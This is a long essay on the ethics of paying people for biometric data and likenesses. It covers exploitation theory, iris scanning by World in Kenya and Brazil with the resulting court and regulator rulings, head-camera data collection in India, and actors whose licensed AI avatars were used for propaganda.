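Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. It often harms its victims, as slavery does, but the philosopher Alan Wertheimer drew attention to deals that victims willingly accept and gain from. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off with the deal because she would rather lose the money than die. But the seller profits at her expense in the sense that a fair deal would have left her better off still.

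It is hard to say what a fair deal would have been. Economists call the total gain from a trade the surplus. If a scan is worth $100 to Google and a man in the park would accept as little as $2, the surplus is $98. At a price of $5, he gets $3 of it and Google gets $95. A small share cannot be what makes a deal exploitative, even though this split looks unfair. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she keeps 99.9% of the surplus from the water, and the seller still exploits her.

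Some philosophers look to bargaining theory instead. The mathematician John Nash proposed the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If each side values every dollar equally, this is the midpoint between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay. The man who would take $2 should then get $51, and a student who would hold out for $20 should get $60. Both figures are far above $5, but under this formula the buyer still gains by finding sellers with fewer alternatives, as the contractors in Atlanta described doing.

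Wertheimer argued that a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought that a merchant may sell anchors at the going rate but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one that normally sells for £100.

By this test, the $5 payment is hard to condemn. The project seems to have offered students and homeless people the same gift card, so it did not offer less to people who were desperate. If a scan took ten minutes, $5 is equivalent to $30 an hour, about four times the federal minimum wage. A company with a very large collection also gains little from any single face. But several companies wanted dark-skinned faces at the time, and sellers who knew this might have asked for more. The competitive price was probably higher than $5, but perhaps not by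 much.

Benjamin Ferguson, another philosopher of exploitation, adds the condition that exploiters believe, or ought to believe, that their unfair gain wrongs the other person. The alleged reason for choosing homeless people is relevant evidence here, because someone who picks sellers because they seem unlikely to talk to reporters presumably expects that reporters would find the deal worth covering.

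### The case as the contractors described it

If the contractors told the truth, many of the people in the park did not validly consent, and the theory of exploitation is hardly needed to explain what was wrong. A volunteer who hurries past the form does not learn what he is agreeing to. Under Dougherty's principle, the company cannot rely on his decision if he would have refused had he known the facts. The alleged lie about recording is worse. A man who believes the phone is not recording has not agreed to a scan, even if he would gladly have sold one for $5, because nobody asked him for one. The gift card cannot make up for this, since he did not know what he was selling.

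The signed form was still useful to Google. The company required consent and trained the contractors to obtain it, but its staff were not in the park to hear what the contractors said. A form signed in ten seconds by a man who thought the phone was off would have looked the same in Google's files as one he had read carefully. When the story broke, Google could point to its rules and say that the contractors had violated them. A buyer in that position has a record of consent and little reason to check how it was obtained.

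### The same $5 with a full explanation

In a hypothetical version of the deal, a contractor explains everything to the same man. Google wants more dark-skinned faces for its phone lock, will delete the scan when the research ends, and will pay $5. He understands and accepts. The seller is still vulnerable, which is one of Satz's marks of a noxious market, but no one has deceived him.

The main argument that nothing is wrong here is the non-worseness claim. As Kates (2022) states it in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, exploiting someone cannot be morally worse than having nothing to do with them if the deal benefits both sides, is voluntary and harms nobody else. The claim also assumes that the exploiter was free to make no deal at all. Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, describes how people use it to defend sweatshops, arguing that a badly paid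 job is better for the worker than neglect.

On this argument, Google did nothing wrong to the many homeless people in Atlanta it never approached. The man it did approach agreed and has $5 more than they have, so it is hard to see how Google could have treated him worse than it treated them. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* also gives reasons to think that the consent in many standard examples of exploitation is valid. If it is, and valid consent changes what is permissible, then many of those examples are not wrong after all.

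Most philosophers who write about exploitation, including Kates, doubt the non-worseness claim. One reply to it is that some duties begin only when people deal with each other. A woman with a spare room doesn't have to rent it out, but if she does, she owes her tenant a working smoke alarm, even if the tenant would otherwise sleep outdoors. A weaker reply is that walking past a desperate person is worse than people like to think. That may be true, but if Google has a duty to homeless people, it is hardly a duty to scan their faces.

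This reply does not mean that anyone should stop the deal. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) argues that outsiders should sometimes allow a wrong because allowing it does more good than preventing it would.

"No deal" is also an odd comparison in Google's case, because a company that wanted its phone to work for everyone needed scans of dark-skinned faces. Its real alternatives were to pay these sellers more or to recruit others. A defender can answer that the man in the park would have received nothing if Google had recruited students instead, which is true for him.

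Whether a serious wrong remains depends, I think, less on the price than on why the contractor chose him.

 

Matt Zwolinski, who has defended the non-worseness claim, describes a builder who charges the victim of an arson attack the normal price to rebuild her house. The builder profits from her misfortune without exploiting her. If the contractors had approached this man as they approached everyone else in the city, the scan would be a similar case, and there would be little to object to.

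Even a full explanation does not remove the wrong if the recruiters chose a homeless man because he was unlikely to complain. Google's promises to delete the scan and limit its use protect a seller only as far as he can hold the company to them. A man with no address, lawyer or contact at a newspaper can do little if the company breaks them, so he takes on more risk than a student does for the same $5. His signature would release Google from its duty not to scan him, but on Healey's view of consent as a waiver, Google would still have a duty not to take advantage of him.

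A ban on recruiting homeless people would run into Radin's double bind, because they would lose the gift card and still be homeless. Wertheimer saw more promise in limiting the price where one side has the power to set it. A company that needs dark-skinned faces would probably pay $20 for each one rather than give up the feature. A price limit works less well when the buyer can easily go elsewhere.

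### Head cameras in Bengaluru

Developers of humanoid robots now want video of people's hands at work, filmed from the worker's point of view. The investment firm Stellaris Venture Partners estimates that robotics laboratories will need 100 million to 1 billion hours of such video over two to three years. Much of this footage comes from India, where labour is cheap.

In May 2026 representatives of Instawork, a staffing company based in San Francisco, began recruiting in New Thippasandra market in Bengaluru. For *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, Kava (2026) interviewed shopkeepers who wore iPhones on headbands while they served customers and sorted stock. Instawork offered Rs 300 an hour for five hours a day. Within days the rate had fallen to Rs 200 (a little over $2) for most of them, and some had been told it was already lower. Nobody had warned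 them that the rate would change, and they had no written contract.

These sellers knew far more than the people in the Atlanta park allegedly did. Instawork's representatives told them the footage would train robots, and several said they had also heard that the robots might one day do their jobs. Sushmitha, a tailor, said this "doesn't feel okay" but that she was taking the money while it was available.

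The pay was not low by local standards. Instawork was also advertising a salaried job recording scripted kitchen tasks for Rs 25,000 a month. A vendor who recorded for five hours a day at Rs 200 an hour would earn the same amount in 25 days, on top of the shop's takings. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a factory worker in the textile city of Karur who earns $90 a month for working six days a week, or roughly 40 cents an hour. She had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her what it was for.

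Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, told Kava that the vendors' agreement does not make the arrangement legitimate. He cited a 1982 Supreme Court judgment that recognised that poverty can turn work into forced labour. This goes further than the usual philosophical account of coercion, since a vendor who refused the headband would have lost nothing. The change of terms is easier to fault. Sushmitha agreed to Rs 300 an hour and got less. Instawork says that contributors review the rate before they accept any work, and without a written contract the vendors cannot prove otherwise. The company also says that contributors can withdraw and ask it to delete their data, but none of the workers Kava interviewed had heard of this. A signed form would have protected these vendors, though the one used in Atlanta mainly protected the buyer.

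The non-worseness claim applies only when a deal harms nobody else, so it does not cover the vendors' deal. If the robots succeed, they will also compete with tailors who refused the headband. Sushmitha could not have prevented that by refusing, because her week of video is a tiny part of what the laboratories need.

A minimum price in Bengaluru alone would not achieve much either. Awign, another company that collects this kind of video, has gig workers in more than 1,000 cities, so a buyer who disliked the price in one could record in another. National rules would be harder to avoid, and India's IT ministry has begun to look at the trade. It is investigating how Human Archive, a Silicon Valley startup, obtains consent from the Indian gig workers who wear its camera headsets, according to the OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026).

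## Iris scans exchanged for cryptocurrency in Kenya and Brazil

Officials in Kenya and Brazil have already ruled on a scheme much like the one India is investigating. Tools for Humanity, an American company whose founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave people in both countries cryptocurrency for letting it photograph their irises (Free Malaysia Today, *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans*, 2025). The tokens were worth many times the $5 gift card in Atlanta, and critics in both countries objected that poor people could hardly refuse them.

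### What the Orb collects

The company's project, World, was called Worldcoin until 2024. Its scanner, the Orb, is a metal sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. Software converts the iris pictures into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID, a digital credential they can use to show websites that they are human and have enrolled only once. Iris patterns suit this purpose because they differ even between identical twins and change little in adult life, which would also make a leaked scan a lasting problem.

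World pays people for iris scans because its ID is of little use until many people hold it. Websites will not ask for an ID that few of their visitors have, and until they do, few people will sign up without another incentive. Payment in the project's own cryptocurrency provides that incentive and also puts the currency into circulation.

Enrolment in Kenya also supplied training data, as Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner explained in the High Court case *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The company had described the first stage of its work as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". Version 2.2 of its consent form asked for a single agreement to calculating and comparing the unique codes, improving algorithms, training AI models on iris images, detecting whether a user was human, and training staff. People also agreed to have their iris data sent to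 Germany and other countries to train neural networks, the type of software behind most current AI.

Comparing codes gets the person an ID, while training improves the company's software. Someone might reasonably want the first and refuse the second, but the form didn't let them choose separately. They might especially want to refuse training because deleting the pictures doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

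### The Kenyan judgment

The commissioner's office discovered in March 2022 that the company was collecting sensitive data from Kenyans and sending it abroad. In June it told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it could show a clear legal basis. The company's lawyers replied in September that their clients would go ahead anyway. In May 2023 the commissioner ordered a halt, and in August the authorities suspended the project. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for constitutional rights, and four other organisations then went to court.

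The commissioner, who supported them, told the court that each person received 25 tokens worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or $45, for submitting iris data. Orb operators earned a payment for each person they signed up. Several government agencies had also reported, after an investigation, that some staff installed the app on people's phones and accepted the terms and conditions for them.

Tools for Humanity responded that participation was voluntary and informed. It denied that any government-issued currency had been exchanged for personal data, but this denial did not cover the tokens people were offered. It also said it had submitted a risk assessment of the project to the commissioner in June 2022. Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan firm that worked on the project, said it had only done marketing and that users could withdraw their consent and have their data deleted.

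Justice R. E. Aburili ruled on 5 May 2025, agreeing with the organisations on almost every point. The judge found that the companies had begun collecting scans before registering as the law required, and had continued after the commissioner told them to stop. They had no adequate risk assessment, no approval for the Orb as a communications device, and no evidence that they had met the conditions for sending the data abroad.

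The judge found that consent was not free, specific or informed. The companies had disclosed too little, and agents had often accepted the terms on users' behalf. The judge also found that one consent could not cover "a broad and indefinite range" of processing. This finding applies directly to the training of AI models, although the judge did not discuss training separately. The details of the AI training clause therefore come from the commissioner's submissions.

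The finding that consent was not free has the weakest reasoning. The judge called the tokens a possible "irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people and reasoned that people might feel they had to agree in order to receive the reward. The same is true of every paid job. None of the parties had sold a scan, so none of them could tell the court how they had weighed the offer. The finding about the agents is much harder to dispute. If an agent who earns a commission taps "accept" on someone else's phone, that person has not agreed to anything, whatever the size of the reward.

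The court prohibited the companies from collecting or processing Kenyans' scans without an adequate risk assessment, or with consent obtained by offering the cryptocurrency. It ordered them to erase the existing data within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision, and Tools for Humanity has since deleted it. The orders did not require people to return their tokens, so Kenyans who sold a scan kept the payment and had the scan deleted. But the erasure order covered only the biometric data and did not mention any model trained on it.

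The organisations had also asked the judge to order the government to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data. The judge declined because the commissioner was already working on legislation. Kenya therefore has a ruling against one company's offer but no general rule on when someone may pay for data.

### Brazil stops the payment

World opened in São Paulo in November 2024, and Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began an inspection the same month. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that online posts offered about 600 reais ($105) in cryptocurrency, roughly 40% of the monthly minimum wage, for a few minutes' work. By the company's count, at least 400,000 residents of the city had accepted by February 2025. One, 51-year-old Débora, saw it as a chance to start investing in cryptocurrencies.

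On 23 January 2025 the ANPD ordered the company to stop offering compensation, in cryptocurrency or any other form, for a World ID created by scanning irises in Brazil. The company appealed, and the order was on hold until the authority's directors rejected the appeal in a vote held between 7 and 10 February (ANPD, *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025*, 2025).

Director Miriam Wimmer wrote the main opinion, which another director, Arthur Sabbat, quotes at length in a later vote, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025). Wimmer argued that money was often people's main or only reason for agreeing, and that they gave little thought to future risks or even to the purpose of the scan. People in need might feel compelled to consent to meet immediate expenses. This danger grew with the inequality of power between the two sides, which in this case was partly financial. The authority's inspectors added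 that the harm would be hard to undo, and that an iris scan is sensitive data, for which Brazilian law sets a higher standard.

The directors were also concerned that many people seemed not to know the company was using their data to create a global digital identity. Sabbat adds that World had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying districts and places that many low-income people passed through.

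The directors suspended the payment as a precaution. Scanning remained lawful, provided that people agreed to it freely and knew what they were agreeing to. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, stresses that the inspection was still open and that the authority might yet find the consent valid.

In March the company asked the ANPD to treat the order to suspend payment as obsolete. It had moved the reward into a separate mini-app that users had to install themselves, and had told staff at the scanning sites to stop explaining it or helping with it. The reward would arrive gradually and depend on use of the service. Miola replied that people would still be paid for a scan. Adding steps between the scan and the payment did not suspend the payment.

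World also proposed to stop relying on consent and instead use a provision of Brazilian law that allows sensitive data to be processed without consent to prevent fraud in electronic identification. The rules on consent would then no longer have applied to the payment. People could also have lost the right to withdraw, which applies to consent but not necessarily to other legal grounds. Miola pointed out that the company itself had called consent the most protective basis for the people concerned. On 24 March the directors refused both requests and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day the company defied the order.

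World's third proposal, in May, was a referral scheme. A person would get no tokens for being scanned, but after 24 hours she could invite friends and earn tokens whenever one of them was scanned. The ANPD's inspectors concluded that this was compatible with the order because it appeared to break the direct link between a person's own data and a payment.

Sabbat disagreed. In his view only the form had changed, because payment still depended on someone handing over biometric data. He noted that referral bonuses are common in transport and financial services, but there the new customer gets a service, whereas here the deal was for the biometric data itself. Wimmer and the authority's president voted with him, and the directors' decision of 6 August 2025 kept the ban.

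The inspectors had a point about the first person in the chain, whose own scan earned her nothing directly. But she would know that she had to be scanned to start earning, and her friends would hear about the project from someone who stood to profit if they agreed. The scheme would have put ordinary users in the position of Kenya's Orb operators. It could also have spread the money less evenly than a flat payment. If 100 people enrolled and all but the first came by invitation, the company would owe 99 rewards, and a few recruiters might collect most of them. Anyone who recruited nobody would have given the same data for nothing.

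### World's answers and the 2026 lawsuit

In January 2025 Tools for Humanity denied that it paid for iris scans, according to A Gazeta do Amapá, and said inaccurate reports had misinformed the ANPD. In March it said the reward was for using the app and the currency. These answers are hard to reconcile with online posts that offered 600 reais for a scan.

The company's technical answer is stronger. It says it keeps no biometric database of Brazilians, and that it processes the data locally and splits the result into fragments. It uses secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate something together without any of them seeing the whole input. Academic institutions abroad receive the fragments and do not retain them after verification. If this is right, a thief who broke into one institution would find nothing usable, and the ANPD's concern about irreversible harm would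 be weaker. Sabbat said the inspectors still had to examine, among other things, whether the company's anonymisation was adequate.

The São Paulo city council also set up an inquiry (Biometric Update, *Brazilian parliamentary commission extends investigation into Tools for Humanity*). Its final report led prosecutors in the state of São Paulo to sue Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud company in July 2026. They allege misleading advertising and exploitation of consumers' vulnerability, and say that Tools for Humanity kept giving benefits through its app after the ANPD's order (Gonçalves 2026, *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*). They want a permanent ban on scanning irises for payment, deletion of the data and at least R$240 million in damages. That is about R$600 for each of the roughly 400,000 people scanned, close to what many of them originally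 received.

While the case is pending, the prosecutors have asked the court to preserve the data as evidence and suspend any new scans made in return for benefits (Albuquerque, 2026, *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*). Amazon's company replied that it had found no accounts belonging to the organisations under investigation.

### Offers that are too good

Both countries' reasoning resembles the concern of medical research ethics committees about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of the risks. The Belmont Report (1979), which shaped American rules on research with human subjects, describes this kind of improper influence as an excessive or inappropriate reward offered to obtain compliance.

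The bioethicist Ruth Macklin gave an early defence of the concern in *"Due" and "Undue" Inducements* (1981). She feared that payment could blind volunteers to a study's dangers, which is almost exactly Wimmer's worry. She also feared that it could lead them to hide facts about their health that would have excluded them, but this hardly applies to iris scans, which don't require good health.

Ezekiel Emanuel, another bioethicist, thinks the worry is mostly confused. In *Ending Concerns About Undue Inducement* (2004), he argues that an inducement is undue only when it meets four conditions: it offers something desirable, it is so large that it is irresistible, it causes the person to judge badly, and that bad judgement exposes them to a serious risk of harm. Taking a job for the money meets the first condition and sometimes the second, and people don't generally consider it wrong. Ethics committees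 must already reject studies with unreasonable risks, and once they have done so, the fourth condition cannot be met, however large the payment.

Brazil's directors relied heavily on the fact that people came for the money. Emanuel's argument seems to favour World here, because wanting money does not make a decision mistaken, and Débora got the cryptocurrency she wanted. But his argument depends on someone independent having checked the risks before any money is offered. For iris scans, the nearest equivalent is the risk assessment that Kenyan law requires, and the High Court found that the companies had not done it properly. By Emanuel's reasoning, World's scanning in Kenya should have stopped until someone had assessed the risks, whether or not anyone was paid.

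Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, consider most incentives harmless. They become concerned when the subject depends on the researcher, when the risks are especially high, when the research is degrading, or when only a large sum will overcome a person's strong aversion to taking part, particularly if the aversion is one of principle.

This last condition separates people whom the ANPD treated alike. A woman who believes that no company should hold a record of her body, but agrees to a scan because her rent is due, has sold something she thought she should keep. Débora seems to have had no such objection. Staff at the scanning site would see no difference between the two women, which is an argument for a general rule, but that rule denies Débora her tokens to protect the other woman.

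Evidence from medicine suggests that payment distorts judgement less than Macklin feared. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested this in two real clinical trials by randomly varying how much people were offered to join (*Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, 2021). In the trial on giving up smoking, about 22% enrolled when offered nothing and about 47% when offered $500. An undue inducement should make people less sensitive to the risks they perceive, but the researchers found no sign that larger payments did so. However, these patients had research staff to explain the study and a committee that had approved it, so the finding is little evidence of what happens when an operator on commission accepts the terms for someone else.

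### Too little and too much

Raising the price addresses the worry about exploitation, also raised in Atlanta, that the buyer pays a poor person too little. But it adds to the worry about undue inducement, because a higher offer is harder to refuse.

If an iris scan is worth R$2,000 to World and a man on the outskirts of São Paulo would accept R$50 for it, the bargaining solution that splits the gain equally sets the fair price at R$1,025. That is well above the offer that the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, stopped for unduly influencing people's consent. The company would be accused of exploiting him if it paid R$50 and of unduly influencing him if it paid R$1,025.

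The range between paying too little and paying so much that people feel unable to refuse also narrows with poverty. A lawyer might find R$1,025 fair and still feel free to refuse it. For a man with no savings, any fair sum may be large enough to override his doubts, so there may be no price that is both fair and free of undue pressure. A regulator that takes both concerns seriously could end up forbidding companies to buy scans from poor people at any price while allowing them to buy from everyone else.

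A standard compromise in research ethics is to pay volunteers for their time and effort at about the rate for unskilled work, as Dickert and Grady (1999) recommend in *What's the Price of a Research Subject?* A hospital can then pay a fair amount for a long and tedious study without tempting anyone into a dangerous one. The compromise fails for iris scans, because a scan takes minutes and the company is buying a lifelong identifier, not the person's time. At Brazil's 2025 minimum wage of about R$7 an hour, ten minutes would earn a little over R$1, less than a bus fare. That would not tempt anyone unduly, but it would be very little for what the company gets.

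The price does not have to settle both complaints, though. Undue inducement is a problem of judgement, so a regulator can treat it by changing how people decide. It could require a few days between the offer and the scan, forbid commissions for operators, and make the company explain the risks before it mentions the reward. World's referral scheme included a 24-hour wait, but it came after the scan, too late to help anyone change their mind. With those protections, a higher price would be less worrying. They would not help a man who understands everything and sells because he has no other way to buy food, since the problem is his situation and not his judgement.

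### The risk without the money

Brazil's rule oddly lets a woman in São Paulo have her irises scanned, with whatever risks that carries, but bars the company from paying her for it. This contradicts Brennan and Jaworski's view that people may sell whatever they may give away. If the scan is dangerous, it is hard to see why the ANPD should allow it at all, and if it is safe, the ban only deprives people of R$600 they could use.

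The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, argues that payment affects whether a person has consented, without relying on the idea that a price degrades the iris. Someone who comes for the ID without expecting a reward has presumably thought about whether she wants an ID. Under Brazilian law her agreement makes the scan lawful, while an agreement bought from someone in need may not. The argument assumes that money distorts people's judgement more than other motives do, and Emanuel would want evidence of that.

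In practice the ban on payment worked more like a ban on scanning. Sabbat records that the company had stopped operating in Brazil by the time it proposed the referral scheme, which suggests that few people would have come for the ID alone. The ban kept new people from the risk, but also from the money. People like Débora, who had weighed the offer and liked it, lost out and got nothing in place of the tokens, which is another instance of Radin's double bind. The 400,000 people who had already enrolled kept their tokens, but the ban did not remove their scans from anyone's files.

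The objection would be stronger if a bank or a dating app began to require a World ID. People who needed the service would then accept the scan without payment, and the pressure on them could be greater than the pressure from an offer of R$600. A ban on payment would not address that pressure, and neither would Kenya's order, which forbids the use of consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency. The Kenyan court's requirement of an adequate risk assessment would still apply to unpaid scans.

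### Laws against resale

Some American states have regulated companies' sale of biometric data. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the face, hand, iris or retina. Under section 15(c), a company that holds one of these may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it. The act lets companies disclose biometric data to others if the person consents, but it makes no such exception for selling it.

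The act does not stop people from selling their own scans. Section 15(b) lists "purchase" among the ways a company may obtain one, if it first explains in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and gets the person's written release. World could therefore offer someone in Chicago tokens for an iris scan, but it would break the law if it sold the scan to an advertiser, even with her agreement.

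Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 is broader in one respect. It forbids a company that controls personal data to "sell sensitive data", which includes biometric data as well as details such as a person's health, religion and precise location. It too has no exception for consent, whereas most state privacy laws let companies sell such data if the person agrees. A sale means an exchange with a third party for money or something else of value, so this law also leaves people free to sell their own data. Companies may collect or process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer has requested. Comparing iris codes would probably pass that test for someone who wants a World ID, but training AI models on her iris images probably would not.

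Such laws avoid much of the dilemma over price because they reduce the risk from later holders without restricting the payment. If the first buyer cannot resell the scan, Emanuel's fourth condition becomes harder to meet, and a generous price is less troubling. The poor seller still earns income, though she may get somewhat less because a scan that cannot be resold is worth less to the buyer.

The main weakness of resale bans is that a company may profit from a scan without selling it. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2021), people sued Microsoft under the Illinois act, alleging that it had used their photographs to improve its face recognition. A federal judge in Washington State dismissed their claim under section 15(c) because they had not shown that Microsoft's products gave customers access to the biometric data itself. On that reading, a company can train a model on iris scans and sell the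 model, as long as customers can't get the scans from it. A resale ban would not have stopped World from training the neural networks mentioned in its Kenyan consent form, but Maryland's limit on collection might have.

Brazil's data protection law already lets the ANPD regulate or prohibit the sharing of sensitive data for economic advantage, a provision Sabbat cited when he rejected the referral scheme. The ANPD could use it to restrict companies that pass on iris scans for profit while still letting Débora sell hers.

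## Actors who licensed their faces for AI avatars

Resale bans help people who expect a company to keep their scans to itself, but actors who license their faces for AI avatars have agreed to let paying customers use their faces in videos the actors never see beforehand. An avatar is a computer-generated presenter that looks and sounds like a real person and reads out any script a customer types. It is one kind of digital replica, an AI-generated imitation of a particular person's likeness.

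Synthesia, a London company, offers more than 230 ready-made avatars, mostly to businesses that want training and information videos without hiring a presenter. Alexandru Voica, its head of corporate affairs, says in *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (2025) that real actors supply these faces and license them for three years in return for a flat fee. According to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, such companies film an actor for half a day with a green screen and a teleprompter. The actor runs through a range of emotions, and the software can then make the avatar say anything in any language.

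### The faces of two governments

Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600 when he was sleeping on a friend's sofa and needed the money. He later discovered that someone had used his avatar to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup.

€4,600 is very good pay for half a day's work, but it comes to about €128 for each month of the licence, however many videos customers make with the actor's face.

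Dan Dewhirst, another British actor, signed with Synthesia in 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most acting work. According to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?*, the scope of the agreement worried him, so he contacted his agent, his union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his avatar for illegal or unsavoury purposes. Two years later he saw his avatar as a news anchor, which he told the trade publication Deadline made him "literally the face of fake news". The avatar told viewers that Venezuela was thriving and that the media had exaggerated its financial troubles.

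Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) describes similar videos from an invented channel called House of News, which Venezuelan state television showed as if they came from real American broadcasters. Other Synthesia avatars had praised Beijing's diplomacy on another invented channel, Wolf News. Victor Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive, said the Wolf News videos broke the company's terms of service, but that it was very hard to establish that one of them was misinformation. The company banned the account that made videos supporting Burkina Faso's military government and did not disclose who was behind it.

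Voica told AFP in 2025 that a few videos had slipped through three years earlier, partly because the company had not properly enforced its rules against "factually accurate but polarising type content" and propaganda.

### Consent to a script nobody has written

These actors gave much better consent than the people in the Atlanta park allegedly did. Nobody hid the purpose of the filming from them, and Dewhirst took more advice than most people do before signing anything. Dougherty's disclosure principle does not help Dewhirst much, because it is hard to name a fact that Synthesia withheld from him. In 2021 the company did not know that a customer would use his avatar to praise the Venezuelan economy. His stronger complaint is that Synthesia broke an assurance it gave him.

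Dewhirst had wondered, as he read the contract, what anyone would want an avatar to say that a human presenter would refuse to. A presenter can turn down a script, which protects viewers as well as the presenter, and Dewhirst was giving up that ability. An avatar reads whatever it is given, so those with the most to gain from it include people human presenters would turn down.

A contract can try to make an actor's consent specific by listing forbidden uses. In October 2024, Adam Coy, a New York actor and director, sold a company called MCM a one-year license to his face and voice for $1,000. His contract ruled out pornography, alcohol and tobacco. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and announced coming disasters. The contract did not forbid this, and hardly any lawyer would have thought to add such a ban.

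A contract can instead list the permitted uses, such as corporate training. That excludes the time traveller and the news anchor, but corporate training is still a wide category. A vegetarian actor might be appalled to find her avatar teaching new staff how to run a slaughterhouse, even though the video would be legal, accurate and useful.

Yeates's case also shows why content moderation cannot replace consent. Moderators check whether a video is false or harmful to viewers, but an actor may object to a video that is neither. A customer could use Yeates's avatar to praise Traoré with only true statements, and Yeates would still not want to appear in the video.

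The surest way to get an actor's consent is to have them approve every script, but this removes much of what the customer is paying for. A business that wanted to change one sentence in its fire-safety video would have to wait for the actor to reply.

Defenders of these contracts can argue that the actors accepted a risk, as people do when they take any job without knowing everything it will involve. Television actors sign up for several seasons before anyone has written the scripts. Most avatars are probably used for mundane tasks such as explaining expense claims. Clare Wilson, a director of Gingersnap Models, an agency that has supplied Synthesia with actors for five years, says the company created jobs that would not otherwise have existed. Even Coy, who called watching his avatar "surreal", described the deal as "decent money for little work".

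This defence works for the contract, but not for every video made under it. Yeates knowingly accepted the risk that customers would misuse his face, so he cannot complain that he never agreed to that risk. But accepting the risk is different from agreeing to the misuse itself, just as a cyclist who accepts the risk of being knocked down by a careless driver does not give the driver permission. The television actor is also on set when the later scripts arrive, and can argue about a line or leave the show and accept the consequences. For an avatar contract, then, what the actor can do after signing matters more than better information beforehand.

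An AI avatar of Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, appeared on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes as a surgeon or a gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. His contract prevented him from having the videos removed. Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer who has advised people in this position, told AFP that contracts often give companies worldwide, unlimited and irrevocable rights, and that her clients had not fully understood what they were agreeing to.

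### What Synthesia changed

By March 2025 Synthesia was offering its actors more control. They could opt out at any time, and the company would then delete the avatar so that customers could make no new videos with it. This right is more useful than the right to withdraw training data, because a stock avatar is a separate product that the company can withdraw, while training data is hard to remove from a finished model. But opting out doesn't affect videos that customers have already downloaded and posted, such as the one Dewhirst complained about.

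Synthesia also forbids customers to use stock avatars in paid advertising on social media, and requires a separate release from the actor for broadcasts. Voica says the company monitors what customers make. Other platforms have much looser rules, and an AFP journalist got an avatar on one of them to say outrageous things.

Synthesia's most unusual change was to set aside company shares worth $1 million to grant options to selected actors. It chose actors because customers had used their avatars heavily or because the company had featured them in its marketing. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it is worth something only if the company's value rises. Actors earn their options in monthly instalments over up to four years. Actors in the programme also give the company feedback on its practices.

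If 40 actors shared the pool equally, each would receive options on $25,000 worth of shares. Those options could end up worth far more than Yeates's fee, or nothing. Unlike a flat fee, the scheme links pay to use. But Synthesia chooses who takes part, and it kept the flat fee for most engagements because it considers that fee fair. If opting out of the platform also means leaving the programme, monthly vesting gives the most heavily used actors a reason to stay when they have doubts about a video.

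Nobody offered Yeates money specifically for the Traoré video, and it is unclear what the right sum would be. Paying him per use would have been worse in one respect, because he would have earned money from the propaganda.

### Selling a face by the video in China

Platforms that appeared in China around May 2026 let people selling the use of their faces approve each buyer. The platforms supply faces to makers of ultrashort dramas, which people watch on their phones in very brief episodes. Officials said in September that producers had released 430,000 of these dramas in the first eight months of the year, and that AI had generated more than 90% of them. Chinese law protects a person's likeness, so a producer needs permission to use a real person's face.

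Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026), which draws partly on the state broadcaster CCTV, describes how people license their faces through NCAIGC, Mirafans, ActID and competing platforms. A seller proves her identity, uploads photographs and sets a price per use. Some platforms also ask which roles or scenes she will accept, such as villains, romances or death scenes. When a buyer requests her face for a single use or project, she has 24 hours to accept. If she does, the platform issues the authorisation documents, sends her pictures to the buyer and keeps about 30% of the price.

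On paper, this is far more specific than the avatar contracts. A seller who has ruled out villain roles knows roughly what she is agreeing to, and she agrees again each time. But her control depends on the exact terms. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li Hang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer in Beijing. Li Yunkai warns that, depending on the agreement, one authorisation could cover several productions, permit AI training or let the buyer license the face to somebody else. The lawyer also warns that the effects of a leak may outlast any withdrawal of consent.

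Sellers have mostly not earned the advertised income. An ordinary person can charge about 100 yuan ($15) for a short video, although some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan, and professional actors reportedly ask for as much as 10,000. Advertisements on social media promised nearly 2,500 yuan in three days. After the platform's cut, a seller charging 100 yuan a video would have to appear in about 36 videos to earn that much. The newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily found in October that many sellers had received no payment. Wang Jinlin, a model in the southern city of Guilin, joined ActID in May and has had no requests.

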